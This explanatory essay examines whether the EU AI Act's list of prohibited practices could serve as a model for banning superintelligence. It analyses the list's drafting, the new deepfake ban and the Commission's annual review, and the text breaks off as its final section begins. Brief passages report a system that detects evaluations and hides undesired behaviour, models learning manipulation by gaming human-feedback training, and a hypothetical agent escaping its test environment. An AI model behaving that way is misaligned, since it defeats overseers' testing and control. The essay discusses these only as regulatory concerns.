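# The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices as a model for a ban on developing superintelligence

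## The AI Act's banned practices and the calls to ban superintelligence

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it sets conditions under which companies may sell and use AI. Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, generating sexual images of real people without their consent.

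Since October 2025, a large group of scientists and public figures, and later some legislators, have asked governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The EU already has a statutory list of prohibited AI practices, with heavy fines for breaches and a yearly review, so the list is a natural place to look for a model. Its usefulness as a model depends first on what and whom the Act regulates.

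### How the Act sorts AI

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, with stricter rules for higher levels. The highest level covers the practices banned by Article 5, which the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes as a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods and rights. High-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, are legal, but their providers must meet a set of requirements before selling them. The third level requires transparency. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes have had to carry a label. The Act sets hardly any rules for all other systems.

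A separate chapter deals with general-purpose AI models. The Act distinguishes these from AI systems, though "an AI" can mean either in ordinary speech. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different systems. Roughly, the model is the trained network and the system is the product around it. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a recruiter's screening tool may all run on the same model.

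The Act imposes extra duties for the most advanced of these models because of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the leading models. In the announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission counts loss of control among these risks, alongside cyber offence and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. The Act therefore already addresses the fear behind the superintelligence campaigns, but it does so in the chapter on models, while Article 5 covers systems. The Commission's guidelines apply the bans to general-purpose systems as well, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that they do not discuss the underlying models.

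The Act refers throughout to providers and deployers. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A company that sells a chatbot is a provider, and a bank that puts the chatbot on its website is a deployer; one firm can be both. A provider's duties generally begin when it places a system or model on the market or puts a system into service. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available in the EU, for money or free of charge. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the EU. Neither definition mentions training a model, which is a large part of what a ban on developing superintelligence would have to stop.

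### The ten prohibited practices

Nearly every entry in Article 5 forbids placing a certain kind of system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The practices are listed below in plain words, with their letters from the Act.

Since 2 February 2025:

- **(a)** manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
- **(b)** exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm;
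- **(c)** social scoring, where the score leads to unfair treatment;
- **(d)** predicting that an individual will commit a crime from a profile or personality traits alone;
- **(e)** scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases;
- **(f)** reading people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- **(g)** sorting people by their biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics;
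- **(h)** identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions.

Since 2 December 2026:

- **(ba)** generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent;
- **(bb)** generating child sexual abuse material.

The Commission's overview lists nine practices because it merges the last two. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, lists them under separate letters. Its official text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

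The first eight prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, but the authorities started enforcing them only on 2 August 2026. (The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025, which was the deadline for member states to name their authorities. The later date comes from the Commission, which shares the job of enforcing.) A company that breaches a prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that for small and medium-sized firms the maximum is the lower of the two.

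National authorities enforce the rules for most systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. The AI Office, part of the Commission, handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A leading AI developer that sells its own chatbot in Europe therefore answers to the AI Office for that chatbot.

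The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of the list, explains that these practices are banned because by their nature they violate fundamental rights and EU values such as dignity, equality and democracy. Accordingly, each entry describes a way of using AI on people, and none limits how capable a system may be. A ban on superintelligence would instead start with what a system can do.

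### What the campaigners want forbidden

Definitions of superintelligence share a general idea but differ in detail. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, define it as "AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues distinguish this from artificial general intelligence, which would perform at human level across all cognitive domains and would probably come first.

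The best-known call for a ban comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. The preamble to its *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower threshold, AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The difference matters little in a petition, but it could decide a case for a regulator. A model that beat every human at mathematics, programming and most other mental work, but did poorly at a few tasks, would be superintelligent under the press release's definition and arguably not under the preamble's.

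The institute published the statement on 22 October 2025, the date under which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it. Its operative part is one sentence. The signatories call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, to stay in place until two conditions hold:

1. there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and
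2. there is "strong public buy-in".

The prohibition could be lifted only with both scientific agreement and public support. The reasons in the preamble range from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to national security and possible human extinction.

The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, as well as the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, from opposite ends of American politics, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people had signed before the end of 2025. The institute released the statement with a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute had an interest in that result, and the poll covers only the United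 States, so European legislators can learn little from it about public support at home.

The sentence would be very incomplete as legislation. It names no country, statute or regulator, and it does not specify who would certify the consensus or how to measure buy-in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but as a demand for adequate safety measures before a dangerous technology goes ahead. On that reading, superintelligence would be treated like a new medicine, which stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. The general prohibitions in Article 5, by contrast, contain no condition that would end them, and only new legislation can change the list.

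Others have since tried to fill in the missing parts. Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps that make up training) and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking the specialised chips that such training needs, and further rules would restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports from Washington and London that national bills have followed. The draft agreement and the bills are all free-standing instruments.

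### Proposals to amend Article 5

There is no known formal proposal to add superintelligence to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, whether as a tabled amendment, a consultation response or a campaign paper, even though extending the existing list would be the shorter route to a ban.

The Commission's yearly review contains the fullest record of requests to extend the list. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 respondents to its public consultation suggested new prohibitions. The suggestions the Commission describes concern emotion recognition in migration control, addictive design, scams, cloned voices in consumer services, invented personas in political messaging and sexual deepfakes. One member state raised AI that develops or spreads malware. None of the proposals described concerns superintelligence. This is limited evidence of a lack of demand for a ban on superintelligence,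 because the Commission describes only some of the replies and the consultation closed on 18 July 2025, three months before the Future of Life Institute published its statement.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that added the two newest prohibitions, is a better test. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, four weeks after the statement, so anyone who wanted a superintelligence clause could have tried to add it to that bill. Political groups in the European Parliament and several governments did propose a longer list of prohibitions, and the additions that the Future of Privacy Forum singles out concern intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch whose subtitle mentions the expansion of Article 5, is about the ban on sexual deepfakes and the care needed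 in drafting it.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, met members of the Parliament in Brussels in late February 2026, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation. According to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked them to support a pause and told them that the AI Act "was not designed to address the existential risk" from the race to superintelligence. He pointed to an international framework and Europe's position in the chip supply chain as levers, since a Dutch company makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips. The group's account mentions no request for a new entry in Article 5. When the Parliament debated global AI governance in October 2026, several members compared the potential risks to those of nuclear weapons, but the broad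 agreement described in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) was on international cooperation.

A consultation reply or a little-noticed amendment may still contain such a clause, but two organisations with strong reason to want a ban have focused their public efforts on other ways to get one. One of the two publishes a widely used online edition of the AI Act.

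### Three senses of "model"

Nobody seems to have spelled out how the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 would serve as a model for a superintelligence ban. It could be a model in three senses.

The list of prohibited practices could be the *legal place* for the ban. The EU would add an eleventh practice to Article 5. The Act's fines, authorities, and definitions of provider and deployer would then apply to the ban, and so would its limits. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, nor to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Unless the amendment also changed those exclusions, much of the work that leads to superintelligence could fall outside the ban.

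The list could also serve as a drafting pattern for a separate law, in the EU or elsewhere. A legislator in London or a treaty negotiator might copy the form of Article 5 (a few forbidden practices, each with its own conditions and exceptions, and a fine that grows with the offender's turnover) but write a new scope and definitions. The Act's exemption for research would not be an obstacle, because they could leave it out. They would need to test whether wording designed to prohibit harmful uses can also cover a capability.

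The least demanding way to use the list is as a *political precedent*, which requires only that a large jurisdiction has chosen to forbid some AI outright, whatever safeguards the developer offers. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the prohibitions "red lines" and considers the AI Act the first law in the world to draw them; most earlier red lines came from voluntary commitments and non-binding principles. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence can cite the EU's decision without using the Act's wording, but opponents can accept all ten prohibitions and still argue that outlawing a harmful practice differs from outlawing a level of ability.

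## How the prohibitions on the list are written

An entry in Article 5 is one long sentence of conditions, and a company breaks it only by meeting all of them. There are five kinds of condition: a forbidden act, a type of AI system, a purpose or effect, a threshold of harm, and exceptions. Few entries use all five. The most detailed account of how they work is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, published on 4 February 2025, two days after the first eight prohibitions took effect. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission wrote them to help authorities enforce the bans and companies comply with them.

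### The forbidden acts

Nine of the ten entries forbid placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Point (h), on identifying people remotely and in real time for law enforcement, forbids only use by the police, so it does not stop a company from selling such a system in the EU.

The Commission reads "placing on the market", "putting into service" and "use" broadly. A developer outside Europe places a system on the market by offering access to it over the internet in a single member state. Use covers anything done with the system after that, including unforeseeable misuse. An employer who uses an AI tool to read the emotions of staff breaks the ban even if the seller's contract forbids it. Providers who release a system under an open-source licence are exempt from much of the Act, but not from Article 5.

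Points (d) to (g) cover the second act, putting a system into service, only when it is done "for this specific purpose". Article 3, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A provider's own documents therefore help determine what its system is for. All three acts also require that somebody supplies or uses a system, and the Act exempts research and development before that stage.

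### Manipulation

Point (a), on manipulation, has the most demanding conditions. The Commission counts four:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system employs subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They weaken people's ability to make an informed decision so much that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
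4. The result is significant harm to those people or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

A plausible causal chain must also run from the technique through the decision to the harm.

On the Commission's reading, a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no person intended it to manipulate. A system can learn manipulative techniques from training data that contain many of them, or by gaming reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for the answers people prefer. Deception can arise in the same way. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission calls this particularly dangerous because it defeats human oversight, and considers that point (a) may cover it where significant harm is reasonably likely.

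That example is close to the fears behind the superintelligence campaigns, because a safety test is of little use if the system can tell it is being tested. Point (a) still requires that the deception distort someone's decision (presumably that of the evaluator who approves the system, or of its later users) and that harm follow. A system that could detect tests equally well but was unlikely to harm anyone would fall outside the ban.

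The harm has to be significant, and Recital 29 of the AI Act mentions physical health, psychological health and financial interests. Under the European Commission's guidelines, authorities should weigh how severe and widespread the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the affected people are. Deaths and serious injuries qualify, while bruises and temporary discomfort generally do not. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts may also fall outside the ban, especially if its provider has warned users, built in suitable safeguards and kept it out of sensitive fields such as health and elections.

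Intent matters little here too. The guidelines describe a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could give one of them a heart attack. The Commission applies the ban even though the provider wanted to keep people healthy, because the chatbot is capable of distorting behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent this. Eighteen months later, legislators wrote a similar test into the sexual deepfake ban, combining what a system is able to do with a lack of safeguards.

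### Social scoring

Point (c) has three conditions. The first is again one of the three acts. The second is that the system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The third is that the resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that either takes place in a social context unrelated to the source of the data, or is unjustified or out of proportion to what the people did.

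The entry on social scoring does not require significant harm. The Commission considers treatment unfavourable if a person merely fares worse than others, for instance because an authority singles them out for an extra fraud inspection. The ban applies even if an official also weighs other facts, as long as the score plays a sufficiently important part in the final decision.

Several of the Commission's examples come from public administration. A tax authority may choose returns for inspection by looking at income and property, but its AI tool may not also consider taxpayers' social habits or internet connections. A town may not withdraw benefits from residents because a system has marked them as untrustworthy for returning library books late or putting out rubbish on the wrong day. In another example, a tax authority looks for child benefit fraud using criteria such as low income and dual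 nationality. This resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the Commission cites. The same rule applies to private firms. An insurer breaks it by using unrelated spending data from a bank to set the price of life insurance.

A credit score built from relevant financial data can use the same statistical methods as a prohibited social score and remain lawful. The two differ in where the data come from and how the scorer treats the person afterwards. When an authority checks a system, the provider and the deployer must each show that their own part of the practice is legitimate and justified. On Stuart Russell's reading, the superintelligence statement would put a similar burden on developers.

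### Untargeted scraping of faces

Point (e) is shorter and stricter. Besides the forbidden act, the Commission lists three conditions: the purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database, an AI tool scrapes images without targeting particular people, and the images come from the internet or CCTV. The entry has no exceptions and no harm threshold, so an authority that finds all the conditions met does not have to show that anyone was harmed.

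Most disputes will be about the word "untargeted". The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible. Searching for images of one suspect, or of a defined group of victims, is targeted, so point (e) does not prohibit it. A company cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has the database that untargeted scraping would have produced. The ban also applies to databases with other uses if they can be used for facial recognition. It does not cover voice recordings or scraping without AI. It also does not cover collections of faces that developers use to train image generators, because these generators produce fictitious people and do not identify anyone.

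Point (e) is unusual in banning a preparatory step. It stops companies from building databases of faces, while separate rules in the Act cover the later act of identifying someone. Advocates of a superintelligence ban could cite it as a loose analogy, since they also want to stop something from being made before anyone can use it. But collecting people's faces without their knowledge already intrudes on their privacy, and the Commission quotes the Act's concern about a "feeling of mass surveillance". It is harder to claim that a training run is harmful in itself.

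### The other five original entries

The remaining entries from 2024 combine the same elements in different ways. The table paraphrases the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke.

| Entry and kind of system | Forbidden acts | Purpose, effect or setting | Harm threshold | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | All three | Aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None |
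| (d) Risk assessment of individuals | All three* | Predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | None | Support for a human assessment already based on verifiable facts |
| (f) Systems that infer emotions | All three* | Workplaces and education | None | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) Biometric categorisation of individuals | All three* | Deducing race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | None | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data; some police work |
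| (h) Real-time remote biometric identification | Use only | Law enforcement in public places | None | Strictly necessary searches for certain victims, missing persons or suspects of serious crimes; preventing grave threats |

*Putting into service counts only when it is for the specific purpose.

Only the bans on manipulation and exploitation require proof that a practice causes significant harm or is likely to. Legislators decided in advance that the other practices were bad enough to forbid. A ban on superintelligence would also have to apply without such proof, because its supporters do not want to wait for evidence of the harm they fear.

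### Bans on uses and bans on capabilities

All eight original entries are use-based, meaning that each depends on what a system is for, what it does to people or where someone uses it. A capability-based ban would depend on what a system can do, whatever its use. The Future of Privacy Forum draws a similar conclusion from the wording of Article 5, which forbids "practices", not the technology itself, while the chapter on high-risk AI classifies and regulates systems.

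The same system can be prohibited in some circumstances and allowed in others, with no change in its abilities. A system that infers anger from a voice is illegal when an employer uses it on staff, but point (f) does not cover a shop that uses it on customers. In the shop, the system is subject to the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission expects most systems that benefit from an exception in Article 5 to be classed as high-risk too. Police may not use live face recognition to scan a crowd on the off chance of finding someone, but using it to look for an abducted child can be lawful if they have the necessary authorisation.

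Capability does matter in the guidelines, mostly because it lets authorities act early. The bans cover placing a system on the market, so an authority may have to judge a product before it has affected anyone. For social scoring, the Commission therefore accepts that it is enough for the system to be "capable of" producing the unfair treatment, and it reasons about the fitness chatbot in the same way. The relevant capability in each case is the ability to do one described thing to people, regardless of the system's general intelligence or skill.

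The reasons for the list are also about how AI is used. An EU law opens with numbered recitals that explain its purpose, and the one that introduces the prohibitions starts from the premise that people can misuse AI. According to the European Commission's *Recital 28*, AI can provide "novel and powerful tools for manipulative, exploitative and social control practices". The recital also cites EU values and fundamental rights. The full wording, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 28 Prohibition of harmful and misused practices*, includes non-discrimination, data protection, privacy and the rights of the child among these rights.

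The Commission adds other rights to the recital's list, from freedom of expression and assembly to the presumption of innocence. Neither list mentions the right to life, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects it and a risk of human extinction would engage it. Both lists are open-ended, so a legislator could add that right without contradicting the recital. The recital's focus on misuse is a bigger obstacle. Social scoring wrongs people when it works as its operator wants, whereas the campaigners' main worry about superintelligence is that it might stop doing what anyone wants.

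None of the eight prohibitions covers a model merely because it is very powerful. An authority could not close that gap by reading them broadly. The Commission holds that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines and concern the gravest interference with other people's freedoms.

### General-purpose systems

The original entries are easiest to apply to a product with one function, such as an emotion detector. A general-purpose chatbot can do many things, including prohibited ones its provider may not have intended. The Commission still applies the bans to such systems and divides responsibility between deployers and providers. Deployers must not use any system in a prohibited way or bypass its safety guardrails. Providers must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave or be directly used in a prohibited way.

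Providers therefore have to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against behaviour and misuse that they can reasonably foresee. For a chatbot that might manipulate its users, these include safe design, technical restrictions, user controls and clear information. The Commission wants the safeguards to be effective, verifiable and in place before the chatbot goes on sale. The provider should also exclude prohibited uses in its contracts.

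The Commission expects less of providers when a prohibition depends on a narrow purpose or setting. A provider whose system can recognise emotions may not know whether a customer will use it in an office, a hospital or a film studio, or whether a medical exception applies. The provider can forbid the unlawful use in its terms and explain the rule in its instructions. It must act if it learns that a customer is breaking the rule, but it does not have to monitor everything its customers do.

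It is therefore legal to sell a system that can infer emotions, even though an employer could put it to a prohibited use. If Article 5 banned capabilities, the sale itself would be illegal. Under the guidelines, a provider's responsibility depends on how much misuse it could foresee and what it did about it. But the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the Act itself contains no general duty to install safeguards against prohibited uses for the first eight entries, though it now contains one for sexual deepfakes.

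### The wording of the sexual deepfake ban

The two prohibitions added in 2026 begin with the same three forbidden acts as the others. Point (ba), on intimate material made without consent, covers images, video, audio and anything similar, whether a system generates new material or manipulates existing material. Point (bb) defines child sexual abuse material by reference to a 2011 EU directive.

Neither point has a harm threshold. In the recitals, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the official text, the legislators describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence in itself. The exceptions are narrow. Under paragraph 1b, editing an existing intimate picture is not manipulation if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of the sexual activity, so adjusting the contrast is allowed. Point (bb) allows defences under national law, which can cover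 police investigations and testing a system's safeguards.

Paragraph 1a limits providers' liability under these two points to two cases, so the points don't outlaw every image generator that could produce a forbidden picture. In the first case, producing such material is the system's intended purpose. This is an ordinary use-based rule, and it covers the "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs.

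The second case applies whatever the provider intended. It has two parts, and the provider is liable only if both are present:

- The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the forbidden output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the output, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and that correct misuse which people observe or report.

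A deployer, by contrast, breaks the ban only by using a system *for the purpose* of making the forbidden material. Under Recital 12 of the amending law, a designer who uses a poorly protected image generator for lawful ends does not break the ban, even if it produces a forbidden picture by accident. Under the same recital, someone who bypasses the safeguards of a well-protected generator to make a nude image of a colleague is liable, although the generator's provider may not be.

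The second case is the closest Article 5 comes to a capability-based ban. It names capabilities and the training and architecture that produce them, and the test is what the system can readily be made to do, whatever the provider's intentions or marketing. As worded, it would not require an authority to wait for a victim, because the offence is placing the system on the market and a foreseeable outcome is enough. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the ban covers purpose-built apps and also providers of general-purpose generative AI that fail to put reasonable safeguards in place. A company can therefore sell an image generator for advertising and design, tell its customers not to make sexual deepfakes, and still be in breach.

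But the capability matters only for one kind of output. An authority has to determine whether the system can readily produce a certain kind of picture, video or recording of a real person, which it can do by testing the system. A mediocre generator without filters may therefore be illegal while a far more powerful one with good filters is legal. Superintelligence has no comparable output, so legislators would have to specify one before they could write a similar clause.

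The legislators also chose not to prohibit the capability itself. Recital 12, in the text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, provides that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images, video and audio. A provider complies by controlling the system's output and may keep improving the underlying model. A ban on developing superintelligence would instead aim to stop developers from building the capability.

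Recital 14 gives a legal reason for this restraint. The prohibitions interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but the legislators defend the interference as proportionate because the bans are "closely tailored". They cite the limits on the kind of material covered, and note that providers of systems with other purposes need only take reasonable and adequate measures. Legislators could not defend a ban based on general ability in this way and would need a separate justification.

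### What counts as "reasonable and adequate"

The legality of many image generators now depends on two adjectives that the Act does not define, either in paragraph 1a or among the seventy definitions in Article 3 of the consolidated text. Paul, Weiss think that the new prohibition and the Commission's draft guidance on other parts of the Act together shift more liability risk onto technology companies and their investors.

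Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had raised the underlying problem in April 2026, while the ban was still under negotiation. They supported the ban but asked legislators to specify when a provider would be liable. They argued that no provider can guarantee its safeguards will hold, because users constantly share new ways around them, and that liability for every conceivable use would be especially hard on open-source developers. They wanted the law to cover only systems without adequate safeguards and to exempt those whose safeguards can be bypassed only with considerable effort. If a third party removes a model's safeguards and builds a new product on it, they wanted that party to be liable for the result.

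The final text largely meets these requests. For example, the phrase about significant technical modification protects a provider whose system produces forbidden images only after somebody has substantially altered it. The text is still vague, but the brief's own proposals also relied on "adequate" and "reasonable" without setting a measurable standard for either.

Recital 12 gives the fullest explanation of "reasonable" and "adequate", which it treats as separate tests. Measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. In judging this, authorities must consider known and foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round the measures without significant technical modification.

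The recital also lists possible measures for each stage of a system's development and use. A provider can clean the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. Once the system is running, the provider can filter prompts and outputs, restrict what users may do, detect abuse and respond to reports. A company that offers its system through its own website may be expected to follow up on misuse, because it still controls the system. A developer who has released a model openly has less control, and under the recital this affects which corrective measures are reasonable.

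This gives providers a fair idea of what safeguards to install, but not of how well they have to work. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital requires only a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. The recital gives no figure for either standard. A generator that produced a forbidden image once in ten thousand hostile attempts might meet the recital's standard but not the article's. If the two conflict, the article prevails, because recitals help to interpret an EU law but have no binding force of their own.

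Because the standard refers to the state of the art, it will also change over time. A filter that was adequate in December 2026 may be inadequate once competitors have better ones. The recital requires the measures to be effective as well as current, so a provider that copied the best safeguards in the industry could still be in breach if those safeguards were poor.

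## The annual review of the list and how superintelligence would fare in it

Article 112(1) of the Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 or the list of high-risk uses in Annex III needs amending. The Commission sends its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments. It can change Annex III itself by delegated act, a measure that alters specified parts of a law without a new legislative procedure, but only new legislation can change Article 5.

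The yearly reviews continue while the Commission holds its delegated powers under the Act. The current rule, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), grants most of those powers for five years from 1 August 2024. These powers then renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, so the reviews should run until at least 2029.

In its reviews under Article 112, the Commission must take into account the findings of the Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources". It must propose amendments "if necessary", with particular regard to developments in technology and to the effects of AI on health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 11 requires the AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels and for adding new entries to the lists. The article does not restrict the review to harm that has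 already happened.

### The first review

The Commission missed its August 2025 deadline for the first review, according to *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It adopted the report on 20 May 2026, when most of the evidence was about a year old.

The Commission first had to decide what would justify a new prohibition. The Act sets out criteria for adding high-risk uses to Annex III but none for Article 5, so the European Commission inferred them from the reasons for the existing bans. It settled on at least two conditions, both of which a proposal must meet:

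1. New or emerging AI practices undermine EU values or the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the current list does not cover them.
2. A regulatory gap remains despite other EU legislation.

The Commission also looks for "substantial evidence" and for practices that are especially harmful and abusive. It derived these criteria itself, so it could revise them for a later review without a change in the law.

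It then gathered three kinds of evidence. In May 2025 the AI Office consulted the member states through the AI Board, where they coordinate their work on the Act. Most of those present saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, and nine member states confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that they lacked experience with the prohibitions, which had applied for only three months and which no authority was enforcing yet.

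The public consultation in June and July 2025 was mainly about high-risk systems, with a few questions on the two lists. Of the 547 respondents, 150 were companies, the largest group, 56 were civil society organisations, and 18 were universities and research institutes. About a tenth of respondents, or some 55 to 60, proposed new prohibitions. The Commission counted those who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the percentages are weaker evidence of support for the current list than they appear.

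The Commission looked for evidence of actual harm in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses AI to collect reports from public sources, chiefly the news media. The monitor recorded 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025, which the Commission sorted into six categories. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on data protection and copyright. About a tenth involved products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission analysed about 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents, more closely, and around two thirds of those had some bearing on Article 5. It acknowledges that the database's summaries are brief, incomplete and unverified.

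The table shows how it assessed the main candidates for prohibition.

| Practice | Raised by | Commission's assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intended to develop or spread malware | One member state | Other EU laws seem to cover the risks sufficiently | Further monitoring |
| Emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration | Consultation | No evidence that classifying these systems as high-risk is insufficient | Further consideration |
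| Manipulative interfaces and addictive design | Consultation | Points (a) and (b) cover the worst cases; consumer and platform law may cover others | Further monitoring |
| Scams and financial fraud | Consultation and incidents | Points (a) and (b) may apply if the financial harm is significant | Watch how member states interpret "significant" |
| Sexual deepfakes, including of children | Consultation and incidents | Points (a) and (b) do not apply, because the systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour | Potential regulatory gap |

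Only sexual deepfakes came close to a recommendation, and by then legislators had already agreed on a ban. Bertuzzi reported in March that lawmakers and governments were pushing for one. digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a notice on a Portuguese government portal, dates the political agreement to 7 May, thirteen days before the Commission adopted its report. The digital rights network EDRi later complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators had added the new prohibitions "in a very rushed way".

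The EU can therefore add a prohibition without a recommendation from the review. If enough governments and members of the Parliament wanted a superintelligence clause, they could agree on one while negotiating some other amendment. A favourable review would still help, because it would give the clause an official justification. The legislators refer to the yearly review when they explain the deepfake ban in the recitals of the EU's amending law. They also cite the "deployment and widespread use" of the systems concerned, so they acted once the harm was common.

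### The exclusion of hypothetical harm

One of the six categories of incident covered "hypothetical risks, without having caused any harm as of the time of reporting". The European Commission excluded these incidents from further analysis, which it limited to damage that had occurred or been reasonably likely to occur.

Those two descriptions leave it unclear how to classify near misses. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and its developer stops it before it damages anything. The incident seems to belong in the excluded category because the agent caused no harm, yet harm may have been reasonably likely. The Commission does not explain how it sorted such cases.

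Formally, the exclusion applied only to incident reports, and respondents to the consultation could still propose a ban on something that had never happened. But the Commission also used the incidents to judge the proposals. It rejected some because they did not appear to reach the threshold for prohibition, given the current stage of AI development and the incidents on record. A practice with no recorded incidents is therefore at a disadvantage.

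There are good reasons to rely on evidence of real harm. A database built from news stories contains a lot of speculation, and Article 5 carries the heaviest fines in the Act, so this evidence protects companies from bans based on frightening headlines. It also helps legislators define what to forbid. They could describe precisely what a nudification app produces because so many people had seen it.

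The method works best for harms that come as many separate incidents, because legislators can respond to the early ones and prevent later ones. It would be of little use against the single irreversible catastrophe that the campaigners fear. If they are right, the first incident to meet the Commission's standard could be the catastrophe itself. Article 112 did not oblige the Commission to choose this method, since paragraph 11 refers to "risk levels", and a risk exists before anyone has been hurt.

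### Superintelligence under the two conditions

Suppose someone formally proposes adding the development of superintelligence to Article 5, and the Commission applies the same two conditions as in 2026.

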